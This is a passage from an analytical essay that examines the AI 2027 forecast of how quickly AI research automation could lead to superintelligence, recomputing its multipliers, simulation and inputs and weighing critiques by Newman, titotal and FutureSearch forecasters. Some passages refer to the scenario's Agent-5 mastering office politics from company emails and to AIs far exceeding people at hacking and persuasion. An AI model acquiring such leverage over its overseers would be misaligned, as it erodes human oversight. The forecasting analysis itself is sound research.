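That 0.75 is hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo and Lifland write elsewhere about research taste. The stricter standard would take exactly one jump if the company's median researcher were 3.25 times better than the field's median, which is also the ratio between the company's best researcher and its median. A figure of 0.75 implies a ratio of only 2.4 between the two medians, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put that ratio at 3 or more for taste, and possibly 10. A ratio of 3 would bring the total to about 1.4 jumps, and a ratio of 10 to about 2.5.

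AI 2027 then raises the total from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. The stated reason is that r, the returns to research effort, is expected to be "increasing". This must be a slip, because higher returns would make the step shorter. The adjustment makes sense only if r is expected to fall, as AI 2027 says elsewhere.

### From 1.5 jumps to 95 years

The formula is the same as for the previous step, where one jump multiplied cumulative research effort by 2.25, to 33.75 years, in the forecast's main example. A step of 1.5 jumps multiplies it by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4:

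human-only time from SIAR to ASI = 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75 ≈ 80 years

Without the increase from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps, the result would be 59 years.

The published median is 95 years instead of 80 because Kokotajlo and Lifland draw two inputs from wide distributions rather than using single values. The inputs are the number of jumps and *t*, the human-only years from an automated median researcher to an SAR, which has a median of 5. High and low draws don't cancel out. If *t* doubles to 10 and the number of jumps falls to a third, 0.5, the result is still 80 years. The opposite case, with *t* halved to 2.5 and the jumps tripled to 4.5, is equally likely and gives 126 years. More than half of all draws therefore come out above 80. Drawing the two inputs independently reproduces both the median of 95 and the published 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

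The interval is so wide because the number of jumps is an exponent and *t* affects its base. The table combines the low end, median and high end of each input's 80% interval.

| Years from median researcher to SAR (*t*) | 0.3 jumps | 1.5 jumps | 7.5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 years | 4.4 years | 42 years |
| 5 | 9 years | 80 years | 15,000 years |
| 25 | 480 years | 18,000 years | 62 billion years |

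With *t* at 25, it takes just over three jumps to reach a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top of their range is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software research on fixed hardware would slow dramatically before ASI. Such numbers are best read as meaning that software research alone would not reach ASI. Even at a multiplier of 2,000, a million human years would take five centuries, which helps explain why the forecast's interval for ASI extends beyond 2100.

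### Where the multiplier of 2,000 comes from

The survey of researchers implied that one jump makes research about 10 times faster. On that basis, 1.25 jumps would make it 10^1.25, or about 18, times faster, and would raise the SIAR's multiplier from 250 to about 4,400. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the 18 to 8, as a rough allowance for falling r:

ASI multiplier = 250 × 8 = 2,000

Falling returns are an odd reason for this reduction. They mean that reaching a given level of ability takes more research, which would delay ASI but not make it less useful once it arrived. A better reason to lower the number is that the half jump for generalising covers skills such as law and medicine, which may do little to speed up AI research. Counting only the other 0.75 jumps gives a factor of 5.6 and a multiplier of about 1,400.

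The choice of final multiplier makes little difference to the timing, because most of the time passes near the start, when the multiplier is still close to 250. If the multiplier grows by the same ratio with each human year of progress, 95 human years take about 1.9 months with a final multiplier of 2,000, 1.5 months with 4,400 and 2.2 months with 1,400.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over

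Kokotajlo and Lifland justify the half jump in one sentence. They think an AI that is extremely good at AI research will have many skills that transfer to other fields, especially if its training environments teach general skills, so it won't need to be much more capable to do everything else.

The forecast doesn't depend much on the exact size of this guess. If generalising took two jumps instead of half a jump, the median inputs would give 280 human years instead of 59, which would still take less than six months at the assumed multipliers. The forecast depends more on the assumption that AI research can close the gap, because the multiplier speeds up only AI research.

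Some transfer is likely because the skills overlap. In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman reports Lifland's argument that an AI handling large coding projects must already have learned to decide how to approach a vague problem and to notice when it is on the wrong track. Lifland expects this judgement to help with the subjective work that has been difficult for AI. Running a research programme requires even more of it.

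A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on overlap, is that an SIAR could train an AI to be a good lawyer without being one itself, because it specialises in making AIs better at things. It could build training environments for negotiating contracts, much as engineers built them for coding, and work out how to score the results. If there were few examples to learn from, it could look for learning algorithms that need fewer.

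Another criticism, from Erdil and Barnett, is that AI research requires so many abilities that AI may automate it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it requires many abilities but expect it to be automated early anyway, because companies have strong incentives to automate it, the data are easy to get and the work is mostly cognitive. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the SIAR will arrive later but have less left to learn. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's points about data and cognitive work also suggest that other fields will be harder to automate. For example, an AI company has its own code and experiment records on its servers, but no equivalent for running a hospital.

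Newman's main objection in Second Thoughts concerns the need for real-world feedback. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, has roots going back 20 years and has improved largely by testing cars on real roads, updating the software and testing again. In 2024 it rented a San Francisco car park next to two apartment buildings to hold its idle cars. When the car park got crowded at night, the cars honked at one another incessantly. Evidently nobody on the team had foreseen this, and a simulation can't easily include a problem its designers haven't thought of. Driving is partly a physical skill, but a business strategy or a public health campaign can go wrong in equally unexpected ways.

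In AI 2027, by contrast, nearly all the learning happens inside the company. Newman points out that AIs would have to become superhuman at biology with limited input from biologists, and at business strategy with little chance to run a business. Experts in such fields also rely on tacit knowledge they have never written down. A reader of the essay commented more generally that progress in every other ability needs its own experiments, just as progress in AI does.

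Slow feedback sets a minimum calendar time. Suppose learning to run a company well takes four rounds of trying a strategy and seeing how it turns out, and each round takes three months. An AI could try a thousand strategies side by side, but the four rounds would still take a year, whether its research multiplier was 250 or 2,000. This is Amdahl's law again, and better-chosen experiments would save time only if they let the AI learn enough in fewer rounds.

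A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) might be able to learn other fields quickly if good records exist. In a passage of AI 2027 that Second Thoughts quotes, Agent-5, the story's SIAR, becomes better at office politics than any group of humans by combining its learning ability with the company's internal messages and emails. Companies can also start gathering data long before the takeoff, from AIs that customers already use at work. Transfer within two months is therefore plausible for fields that leave detailed records of what people did and how it turned out, but much less plausible where outcomes take years to appear or nobody recorded the reasons for a decision.

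These hard cases matter because of the word "every" in the definition. If each of 100 fields had an independent 99% chance of quick transfer, the chance that all of them transferred quickly would be only 37%. In some fields, the level of performance required for ASI may not even be possible. Newman notes that computers are far better than grandmasters at chess, but that some people doubt whether anything could be far better than the best humans at forecasting. If the best forecasters' errors are mostly due to chance, no amount of research could produce an AI with twice their lead over the median.

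An AI that far exceeded people at AI research, hacking and persuasion but not at hospital management wouldn't meet the definition of superintelligence, yet it could still bring about most of what happens in the story.

### A milestone in between

The AI Futures Project's newer model adds a milestone between SIAR and ASI called top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). To reach it, an AI has to match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work, though its lead over them may be small. Lifland said on AXRP that getting from TED-AI to superintelligence could take a while, especially without a very fast software intelligence explosion.

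The newer model also defines general ability by jobs. A TED-AI is an AI that could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it appeared today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An ASI could do the same to a far higher standard. The median professional in this definition is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SATs, a US college admissions test, had trained for the job. Otherwise, the required lead would depend on how many people work in a field and how selective it is.

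These definitions are easier to meet than "every cognitive task", since an AI can be unable to do 5% of remote jobs and still qualify. They also allow three months of preparation, so an AI could qualify as an ASI before it had learned to run a particular business, as long as it could learn within that time.

The model still infers general ability from research ability. One parameter sets how far beyond an SAR an AI must be, in median-to-best distances, to count as a TED-AI. The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough". Its model also omits data shortages. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, makes some allowance for overlooked delays by requiring, in a quarter of his simulations, at least six months between the full automation of coding and TED-AI.

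A reader of the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) proposed a test of whether an AI had reached this level. The AI would have to design a machine with many moving parts and hundreds of components that worked as intended and that people could easily make and assemble. The reader doubted that AI would match expert mechanical engineers at this any time soon. The task combines several of the difficulties above, because even human experts have to build a design, see what fails and revise it.

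### Uneven abilities in 2026

Mathematics shows how far AI can get in a field where it can check its work without waiting for real-world results. In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve. By August, an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but didn't reveal how many problems the model had failed to solve.

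The released version, GPT-6 Astra, did much worse at ordinary paid work. It scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, although it had outperformed human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's AI research problems.

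The Opus 5.5 result is the more relevant of the two because the forecast's claim is about skill at AI research. Opus 5.5 beat experts on some research problems and still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects, so skill at research doesn't automatically carry over to other work. But Opus 5.5 is not a SIAR, since it beat the experts on eight small problems with fixed goals and can't yet take over the work of finding and fixing its own weaknesses, an ability the stronger argument for transfer relies on.

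The newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the index. Anthropic's results for this model and up to four others cover a wide range of skills:

| Test | Skill | Claude Fable 5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 89.3% | 79.5% to 87.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many fields | 74.2% | 57.2% to 67.7% |
| Chartography | Reading charts | 73.4% | 44.8% to 72.5% |
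| RoboDojo Sim | Simulated robotics | 64.9% | 27.6% to 39.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% | 17.9% to 21.3% |

Comparing scores across tests doesn't measure how uneven a model's abilities are, because the designers of each test chose how hard to make it. Comparing models is more informative. Fable 5.2 leads on all five tests, by the most in robotics and freelance work, where the other models were weakest. That fits the idea that better AI research improves many abilities together, but Anthropic could also have trained the model for each kind of task separately.

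Abilities can also be uneven within a single field. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) finds that AI accounts for most of the extra security flaws reported in 2026 in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL. But in the data that rate severity, reports of more serious flaws have generally accelerated less, and lists of flaws that attackers have exploited have grown much more slowly than lists of known flaws. METR thinks discovery has probably sped up in mathematics too, but finds the value of the new work hard to measure.

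Low scores outside research may not last long. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5%. About 13 months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Other abilities can evidently follow quickly, but during those months companies were adding chips and could learn from customers' use of their models. The forecast allows about two months for a much larger gain, on fixed hardware. An SIAR could shorten whatever part of those 13 months went into improving algorithms and training environments, but not the time people took to do the work that the models learned from.

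## The simulation and its sensitivity to the inputs

Kokotajlo and Lifland combine the human-only times and the multipliers in a simulation. Each run draws a human-only time for each of the three steps, then works through the steps in order. At the start of a step, the multiplier for the company's current AI sets the speed of research. As the work progresses, the multiplier rises towards that of the next AI. The run adds up the calendar time this takes, and many runs give a range of dates for each milestone.

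### The calendar time for one step

Suppose a step needs *H* human-only years, and the multiplier is *m1* at the start and *m2* at the end. Once the company has done a fraction *p* of the work, the multiplier is *m1* × (*m2*/*m1*)^*p*, so equal amounts of work raise it by equal ratios. Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up all the pieces gives:

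calendar time = (*H*/*m1*) × (1 − *m1*/*m2*) / ln(*m2*/*m1*)

For the step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), this is (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years. The other steps work the same way:

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average multiplier | Calendar years from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
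| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The steps take a little over ten months in total. The average multiplier is the human-only time divided by the calendar time. It is closer to the starting value than to the final one because the slow early work takes most of the calendar time. In the first step, the first two of the four years of human-only work take 69% of the calendar time.

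The formula gives a longer first step than the published median because it leaves out the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. Counting those cases as zero lowers the median draw from 4 human years to about 3.4. That work takes 0.34 calendar years, which rounds to the published 0.3. At the 90th percentile, the formula closely matches the published 0.95 years.

The forecast describes the multiplier as interpolated "over time", which could mean that it grows exponentially with calendar time rather than with the work done. The second and third steps would then take 0.19 and 0.11 years. The published medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years fit a multiplier that grows with the work done.

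Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the top of the 80% interval for the second step, but this is probably a misprint for 5.6. The matching 380 human-only years take only about 6 calendar years, and the latest date they give for an SIAR in the same interval, 2034, also implies about 6.

### How the multiplier rises between milestones

This way of raising the multiplier produces an odd pattern. Within a step, each doubling of the multiplier takes half as long as the one before, but progress suddenly slows at the next milestone. The multiplier doubles every 0.6 months just before the SAR arrives and every two months just afterwards, because the first step assigns 1.7 human years to each doubling and the second assigns 5.7.

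The forecast's own rule for diminishing returns would make this change gradual, because each doubling would need somewhat more work than the last. The choice of curve matters little, though. With the main example's inputs, using that rule within the steps shortens the second step by 14% and the third by 18%.

Whether the multiplier rises smoothly matters much more. If it stayed at 5 until the SAR arrived, at 25 until the SIAR and at 250 until ASI, the three steps would take 23 months instead of ten. A company might come close to this if most improvements reached its AI researchers only through large, infrequent training runs. The company would probably get some benefit between milestones, so the total should fall between ten and 23 months.

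### The range of outcomes

The simulation's dates all assume an SC in March 2027:

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

Applying the formula to the published distributions gives the same median for ASI, about 13 months after the SC. It also gives a rough idea of the chances on either side:

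| Time from SC to ASI | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| 9 months or less, as in the story | 40% |
| 13 months or less | 50% |
| 3 years or less | 65% |
| 10 years or less | 75% |
| No ASI before 2100 | 16% |

The estimate of about a year is the middle of a very wide distribution. In the forecast, the takeoff has a good chance of matching the scenario's pace, but also a one-in-four chance of lasting more than a decade on fixed hardware.

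In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman found the forecast's chart of these results confusing because the probability of ASI seems to drop to zero around the start of 2032, although the legend puts the 90th percentile after 2100. Readers replied that the chart plots the probability for each moment separately, and that the tail is too flat to see. The distributions support this explanation. About 30% of the probability lies after early 2032, but the half of that before 2100 is spread over 68 years, averaging about 0.2% a year.

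In a tenth of runs, the step from SAR to SIAR takes about two weeks or less, and in a tenth, the step from SIAR to ASI takes less than a week. Steps this fast are possible only if the AIs can improve themselves without a new frontier training run.

### Why the medians don't add up

The median for the whole takeoff is longer than the sum of the medians for its steps. For example, suppose a project has two independent steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five years. The median for each step is two months, but the chance that both take two months is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is more than five years.

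In the simulation, a slow first step makes slow later steps more likely. If the steps always went fast or slow together, their medians would add up exactly to the median total time. The steps are only partly correlated, so the two figures differ, but by only a few months.

The same effect can make a takeoff look slower than the forecaster expects, because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the two events. Lifland told AXRP that his median date for an automated coder (AC), the newer model's weaker coding milestone, was about three years before his median date for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. But his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years.

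For this reason, the sum of the three medians, 118 human-only years, is not the median for the whole path. Newman added the same numbers in his essay and warned that this was probably not a valid way to get an overall median.

### Why the tail is so long

Most of the slow outcomes occur when the simulation draws a high value for *t*, the number of years humans alone would need to get from an automated median researcher to an SAR, or for the number of jumps from SIAR to ASI.

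Both inputs affect how many times research effort has to double. With 1.5 jumps, the total effort needed to reach ASI is proportional to the sixth power of 10 + *t*. Raising *t* from 5 to 10 increases 10 + *t* by a third but multiplies the total effort by 5.6. Raising *t* from 5 to 25 multiplies it by about 160.

The simulation also fixes the multiplier for ASI at 2,000, regardless of the number of jumps in a run. Lifland wrote in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the jumps measure doublings of research effort, and that he raised the median from 1.25 to 1.5 because he expected *r*, the returns to research effort, to fall. A run with 7.5 jumps, the top of the 80% interval, could therefore mean that returns fall so far that each improvement takes a great deal of research effort. In that case a fixed multiplier is reasonable, and with *t* at 5 the last step takes about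 25 years.

But a draw of 7.5 jumps could also mean that ASI is much further beyond an SIAR in ability, in which case the AIs would become far better researchers along the way. If each jump still made research 10 times faster, as the forecast assumes between SAR and SIAR, the multiplier would soon pass 2,000, and the whole step would take less than a month. The simulation treats every long distance as a case of steeply falling returns. If ASI is just far away instead, the simulation probably has too many very slow runs, but not if returns do fall steeply.

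### Changing one input at a time

Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that the result is very sensitive to the parameters. The next table repeats the typical calculation with different inputs, changing one assumption at a time. Its totals come from the formula, not from new runs of the simulation, so they are comparable with the ten months in the first row but not with the published 13 months.

| Assumption | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
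|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published median inputs | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 10 months |
| All multipliers halved | 9.5 months | 7.1 months | 3.8 months | 21 months |
| Only the SC multiplier halved, to 2.5 | 7.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 13 months |
| SAR multiplier halved, and later ones with it | 6.3 months | 7.1 months | 3.8 months | 17 months |
| Multiplier stays at 25 after the SAR | 4.8 months | 9.1 months | 3.8 years | 5 years |
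| SC to SAR needs 1.5 human years | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 7 months |
| SC to SAR needs 10 human years | 11.9 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 17 months |
| *t* is 1 year (*r* about 17) | 4.8 months | 13 days | 3 days | 5 months |
| *t* is 10 years (*r* about 2.3) | 4.8 months | 11.3 months | 11.3 months | 27 months |
| *t* is 25 years (*r* about 1.3) | 4.8 months | 6.2 years | 30 years | 37 years |
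| SIAR to ASI is 0.3 jumps | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 6 days | 9 months |
| SIAR to ASI is 7.5 jumps | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 25 years | 25 years |

The time from median researcher to SAR has the largest effect. Across its 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, the total ranges from five months to 37 years. The 10-year case, the forecast's own second example, is well inside that interval but already makes the takeoff last 27 months. These rows keep the first step at 4 human years. In the simulation, a high *t* usually comes with a slow first step, and if that step doubled to 8 human years, the total for the 10-year case would rise to 32 months.

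A long distance from SIAR to ASI can add decades, but a short one can save less than two months because this last step already takes only two months. Lifland's increase from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps adds about two weeks.

The multipliers have a more even effect. Halving all of them exactly doubles the total time. Halving the SC's multiplier alone adds less than three months, because the multiplier still rises to 25 during the first step. The SAR's multiplier matters more because the forecast calculates the later multipliers from it. The row with the SAR multiplier halved is a plausible case, because the forecast's interview-based estimate of that multiplier would fall from 24 to about 12 if it included the same penalty for lack of diversity as the poll-based estimate.

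The row with the multiplier fixed at 25 is an extreme case in which AIs far better than the best human researchers speed up research no more than an SAR does. The takeoff would then take five years, nearly four of them after the SIAR, which shows how much its length depends on gains from research taste. An AI that vastly outperformed human researchers could still arrive 14 months after the SC, so even this case includes very fast progress in AI research.

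Errors in the two kinds of input can also cancel out. The formula divides the human-only time by the multiplier, so halving both leaves the calendar time unchanged, and correcting only one may move the result too far. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Ryan Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

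### What the simulation holds fixed

Kokotajlo and Lifland list two important omissions, which they attribute to lack of time. The first is uncertainty about the multipliers. Every run uses 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, even though one of their methods gives a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the SAR's multiplier. If the later multipliers changed in proportion to the SAR's, the formula's total would be 25 months with a SAR multiplier of 8 and less than four months with one of 139.

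Including this uncertainty would spread out the middle of the distribution, where the published dates look more precise than the evidence allows. It would change the slow tail less, since that already includes runs lasting centuries.

The simulation also fixes at 10 years, "for simplicity", the research effort accumulated before the automated median researcher arrives. With 5 years, the same formulas give a total of 16 months, and with 20 years they give 8 months. This value affects the total less than *t* does, but it is another quick guess whose uncertainty the published intervals leave out.

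The second listed omission is growth in computing power, which matters more in longer runs. If a company's hardware grows fourfold each year, it doesn't quite double in a five-month takeoff, so holding it fixed is a fair simplification. In a 30-year run, the same assumption means the company never buys more chips. The slowest results are therefore poor estimates of when ASI would arrive. When the AI Futures Project added compute growth to its newer model, very slow takeoffs became less likely.

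## How far the guessed inputs can be trusted

The typical takeoff of about ten months depends largely on eight numbers: the human-only time from SC to SAR, the years from an automated median researcher to an SAR (*t*), the research effort accumulated before that, the number of jumps from SIAR to ASI, and the four multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland took only the SAR and SIAR multipliers directly from other people's answers. The other six numbers are mostly their own judgements. Because they divided up the inputs, most reflect only one person's judgement.

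Errors in these numbers can compound. Suppose each of the eight could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the length of the takeoff changed in proportion to each. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the estimated length would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3. If a shared outlook pushed all eight in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of about 26. The real inputs don't affect the result equally, and *t* affects it much more than this example assumes.

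### What would have to go right

In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman asks what would have to be true for the takeoff to happen this fast. By the time ASI arrives in the story, AI research is going 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. Newman suggests one way to get there. The AIs choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and need 25 times less compute per experiment:

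10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500

Newman thinks any one of these gains would be remarkable. If each were half as large, the total would be only about 156. He grants that a real superintelligence would have better ideas than his, so his breakdown can't rule out a multiplier in the thousands. But it shows how many separate achievements a multiplier that large could require, and nobody has measured how likely any of them is.

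Newman adds that the forecast holds only if nothing unforeseen gets in the way. He cites Hofstadter's law, a half-joking rule that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo replied that this just restates the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Newman argues that people do this because surprises are more likely to slow an efficient plan down than to speed it up. He also quotes a rule from the Google engineer Jeff Dean that a large computer system generally needs a redesign every time it grows 100-fold, and he expects a 2,500-fold acceleration to bring surprises too.

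The takeoff simulation uses fixed multipliers, so it allows for surprises only through its wide ranges for the human-only times and the number of jumps. No run includes, for example, a blind spot in the AIs' research that goes unnoticed for months and cuts the SAR's multiplier from 25 to 10.

### titotal's objection to guessed gaps

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the group's forecasting, which Lifland discussed on AXRP. The critique covers the forecast of when an SC will arrive, not the steps after it. But that forecast also includes guesses about how long it will take to get from one level of ability to the next, much like the guess for the step from SC to SAR.

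titotal's main problem with such gaps is that nobody can check a guess about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Adding more of them doesn't help. In titotal's view, a complicated model has to justify its complications with evidence or strong reasoning, because every extra parameter gives the modellers another chance to arrive, without meaning to, at the answer they already expected. titotal also found that one of the most influential numbers in the SC forecast had the same value in every run, and that the forecasters had given little reason for it. The takeoff forecast has the same weakness in its fixed multipliers.

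Readers of the critique disagreed about how much this matters. One had little sympathy for the complaint about guesses, because forecasting always involves some, and thought the comparison with physics was unfair. Another saw the model as a formal statement of its authors' beliefs, so anyone who already rejected their arguments would have no reason to accept them after seeing the charts.

That second view fits the takeoff forecast well. In nearly all of its runs, AI's self-improvement accelerates on fixed hardware, almost entirely because of the guess about *t*. The simulation therefore gives a reader who doubts that guess no evidence about whether progress would accelerate.

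Another objection was to using exact probability curves for vague intuitions. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, use a lognormal curve for the distance from SIAR to ASI. Someone with a rough sense that the distance is "probably a jump or two, but possibly many more" could just as well have chosen a different curve, and that choice affects the published probabilities, mostly in the slow tail.

### Inconsistencies within the forecast

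The forecast contains some material for testing its own reliability, because in several places the same people estimated the same quantity more than once.

For the SAR's multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland got 417, 26 and 24, and dropped the 417 as too high. Rejecting an implausible total is reasonable, but it means they trusted their intuition about the total over their intuitions about its parts. If they had kept 417 and raised the later multipliers in proportion, the typical takeoff would have taken two and a half months instead of ten.

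AI 2027 kept the same piece-by-piece method for the SC, and the Forethought interviews suggest that its estimate of 5.8 is too high. In those interviews, the piece-by-piece method gave a total of about 14, 2.8 times the direct answers of about 5. If the SC estimate is too high by the same proportion, the true figure is about 2. The first step would then take eight and a half months instead of just under five, and the whole takeoff would take 14 months.

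The discrepancy may be smaller than that, because the direct answers covered hardware as well as software. If the product of 14 is compared with the forecast's software-only figure of 10, it is only 1.4 times too high, the SC's multiplier is about 4, and the takeoff lengthens by less than a month.

The five researchers also didn't all err in the same direction. Researcher 3's separate factors multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, half the direct answer of 3. So the interviews are better evidence that an expert's answer to this kind of question can change severalfold with the wording. They don't establish that people always give inflated answers when they work piece by piece.

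The most consequential inconsistency is between the two 90th percentiles for the time from SC to SAR, 10 and 20 human-only years. To derive *t*, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from 20 and add up to three years for the stretch before the SC, which is roughly how they reach the 25 years at the top of their interval. Starting from 10 would have given about 13. With the other inputs at their medians, the choice has these effects:

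| | *t* is 13 years | *t* is 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only time from SAR to SIAR | 99 years | 394 years |
| Calendar time from SAR to SIAR | 1.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Calendar time from SIAR to ASI | 2.3 years | 30 years |
| Whole takeoff | about 4 years | about 37 years |

A slow takeoff therefore lasts either four years or several decades, depending on which of the document's two figures the reader uses. The lower figure is closer to what the forecast's breakdown of this step implies. Correcting the mistake would barely change the median but would make very slow takeoffs less likely, so not all of the forecast's errors make takeoff look faster.

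Other slips matter less. The low end of the penalty for lack of diversity is 0.25 in a table but 0.28 in the text, and the survey result of 6.25 appears elsewhere as 6.5. These slips, the arithmetic error in the compute poll, and the confusion over whether *r* rises or falls suggest that nobody checked the whole finished document.

### What the outside forecasters expected

The FutureSearch forecasters also estimated calendar times, four of them for the first step and three for the second:

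| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 5.6) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, human-only time | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) |

The FutureSearch medians for the two steps add up to about a year and a half, while the forecast's medians add up to about seven months. Neither total includes the last step to ASI. For the second step, the FutureSearch forecasters assumed that an SAR would arrive in 2027. They might have given a longer time without that assumption, because an SAR that early would suggest that progress was easy.

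For the second step, they estimated that people working without AI would need less time than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but that the step would take more than three times as long with AI's help. They must therefore have expected AI to speed up the work much less. Dividing their human-only time by their calendar time gives an average speedup of about 11.5. The high ends of their two ranges give 13, and the low ends give 17.5. In the forecast, the speedup rises from 25 to 250 over this step and averages 64.

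So the FutureSearch forecasters disagreed with AI 2027's forecast about the multipliers, not about how much research remains. If their implied multiplier of 11.5 and the forecast's 19 human years are both right, the second step takes about 20 months instead of less than four. Three people's combined answers can't settle which multiplier is right, and those answers may include delays that the forecast leaves out, such as waiting for training runs. But their multiplier is lower than the forecast's starting value for an SAR, which is a large disagreement about the forecast's most important claim.

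Neither group had an SAR to observe, so one way to judge their forecasts is by how well each kind of forecaster has predicted AI progress so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

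AI 2027 was also somewhat optimistic about the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the story's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

These records count against a simple appeal to the planning fallacy, because most AI forecasters have recently overestimated how long progress would take. They also give some reason to expect the truth to lie between the FutureSearch estimates and the forecast's. But the forecasters were scored on predictions about AI that was still built mostly by people. Someone who is good at extending benchmark trends may have no special insight into how much an SAR would speed up research.

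### Why the authors published their guesses

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast, describing it as highly uncertain and substantially dependent on intuitive judgement. They regret this but consider it necessary, because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

Rejecting these guesses often means relying on others that are left unstated. Someone who dismisses a one-year takeoff without giving numbers must still believe that people would need longer for the remaining research than AI 2027 assumes, or that AI would speed it up less. A model with no term for AI's help with research in effect sets the speedup multiplier at 1, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

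Estimates based on measurements also require judgement, as the dispute over *r* shows. Tom Davidson, whose estimates are lower than the forecast's, works mainly from how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses the other half of progress, which is how much more compute the older algorithms would need to match the newer ones. That amount could be enormous. They suggest that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, but they think doubling isn't enough. Nobody has a good way to measure the right correction, so even his data-based estimate includes a large guess.

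Publishing a guess also lets other people correct it. Lifland told AXRP that titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, had found real problems in the group's forecast of when an SC would arrive. The group changed its model and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland wishes more people would pick the parameter they think is most wrong and explain why. The FutureSearch answers show how this can help, since writing down both the human-only time and the calendar time revealed that the disagreement was about the multipliers.

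In the same interview, which AXRP recorded months before releasing it in August 2026, Lifland said he agreed with some of titotal's specific criticisms but with almost none of the arguments against the value of such work, which he thought the critique was "too dismissive" of. He said relying on intuition is an unavoidable problem in forecasting when AGI will arrive, until people find a trend and broadly agree on how to extend it. There is no trend yet for the steps after an SC.

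But publishing a model isn't always better than having none. A participant in the discussion of titotal's critique gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and an influential paper on government debt helped justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases people trusted a weak argument too much because it came with numbers. titotal thought AI 2027 was having the same effect, because casual readers would mistake its charts for rigorous extrapolation.

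titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended choosing plans that would work whether AI develops quickly or slowly. One reply was that such plans are hard to choose without at least a rough idea of how likely each case is. A plan that costs little can allow for almost anything, but a government deciding whether to halt AI development has to weigh a large cost against some probability of a fast takeoff.

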